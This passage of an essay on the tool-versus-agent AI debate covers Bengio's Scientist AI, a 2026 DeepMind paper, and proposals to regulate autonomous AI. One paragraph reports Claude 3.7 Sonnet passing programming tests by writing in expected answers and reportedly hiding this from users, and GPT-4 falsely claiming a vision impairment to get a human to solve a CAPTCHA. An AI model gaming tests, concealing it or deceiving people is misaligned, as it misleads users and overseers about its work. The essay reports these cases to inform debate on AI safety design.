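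This is an improvement, because people can read the rule and argue about it. But the system still affects events by choosing what to tell people, the same problem that worried critics of oracles. Whoever writes the scaffold is now responsible for that choice.

Gwern had argued that a system learns much faster if it can choose its own tests. Scientist AI could choose tests, but people would carry them out. In the beekeeper's case, probabilities of 70% and 30% for the two theories leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The system would recommend a reliable mite count because it would remove all of that uncertainty. Weighing the hives would remove none if both theories predict the same weight.

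This gives Scientist AI much of the benefit of choosing, but it may have to wait for a person. How much the delay matters depends on the experiment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, points out that even a very fast AI has to wait for chemical reactions and other physical processes. If a trial lasts a month, the hour a person takes to set it up makes little difference. But a software test may take only seconds, so an agent that ran its own tests would be far ahead.

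Bengio's group largely agreed with the critics of tool AI about competition. They cited an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and wrote that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They saw global coordination as the only solution, and hoped governments would find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits. The 2026 paper adds an argument that a good enough predictor could predict text as well as a language model does, but no experiment to support it. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that such a predictor could compete with agents at long tasks.

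### When text counts as an action

Genewein and colleagues treat a model that answers questions as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. This fits their measure of intelligence, which co-authors Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter invented. The measure is roughly an agent's average performance across all tasks that a computer could simulate. If being intelligent means performing well as an agent, an intelligent system that isn't an agent is almost a contradiction.

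In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's group had accepted that an oracle may count as an agent, because its users act on what it tells them. But they thought the danger came from combining that influence with a goal. For example, a predictor that tried to maximise its accuracy over many years might try to make the world more predictable. Treating text as an action shows that a predictor has some influence, but its training determines whether it would use that influence to pursue a goal.

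Genewein and colleagues also credit Scientist AI to Lu and colleagues (2024). This seems to be a mistake, since Bengio's group presented both the name and the design as their own. Genewein and colleagues probably confused it with The AI Scientist, a similarly named 2024 system by Chris Lu and others. That system runs experiments and writes papers by itself, so it is much closer to what Bengio wanted to avoid.

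The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* objects on practical grounds that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, so they can't make an AI a docile tool just because they want to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this from them. In an earlier test, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The supplement concludes that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

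These models had learned by imitating people and earning rewards, and Bengio's group blames the same methods for the problem. The disagreement is about whether a different kind of training would avoid it. Scientist AI would also depend on a neural network that people can't fully interpret. If such networks tend to acquire goals once they become capable enough, *C* could be large, and the theorem would guarantee very little.

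### From default to law

Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default, but by 2025 people who still favoured them were asking governments to intervene. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has called for tool AI that people can control instead of general AI that could replace them. Bengio's group based its three-part account of agency partly on Tegmark's ideas and partly on those of the AI researcher David Krueger.

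Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, made a more detailed proposal in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the main danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that society should not build them. Self-driving cars could still act on their own, because they can do little besides drive. He proposed legal limits on the computing power that developers use, and strict liability for the most dangerous combinations of the three traits.

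Under such a law, a tool would no longer have to outperform general agents, because no company could sell them. But people could easily evade a ban on selling agents by building their own scaffolds, unless governments also controlled the underlying models or computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that military and economic rivalry might override regulation, since states that adopt powerful technologies tend to outlast those that resist them.

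### What the leading developers use

The Scientist AI design is very different from how the leading developers train their main models. To adopt it in full, a company would have to relabel its training data, train a new model from scratch, and stop rewarding the model for human approval and completed tasks. If a large company did this despite the higher cost and weaker performance, it would be strong evidence of the debate's influence.

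The guardrail is the part of Scientist AI that most resembles existing products. OpenAI's Operator, for example, had a separate monitor, but that feature didn't come from Scientist AI, because OpenAI's researchers had recommended it before Bengio's group published their plan.

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, who knew of the Scientist AI proposal, pointed to economic pressure to make AI more autonomous. They were researchers at one of the companies under that pressure. Gwern, a writer who wasn't selling agents, had made the same argument in 2016.
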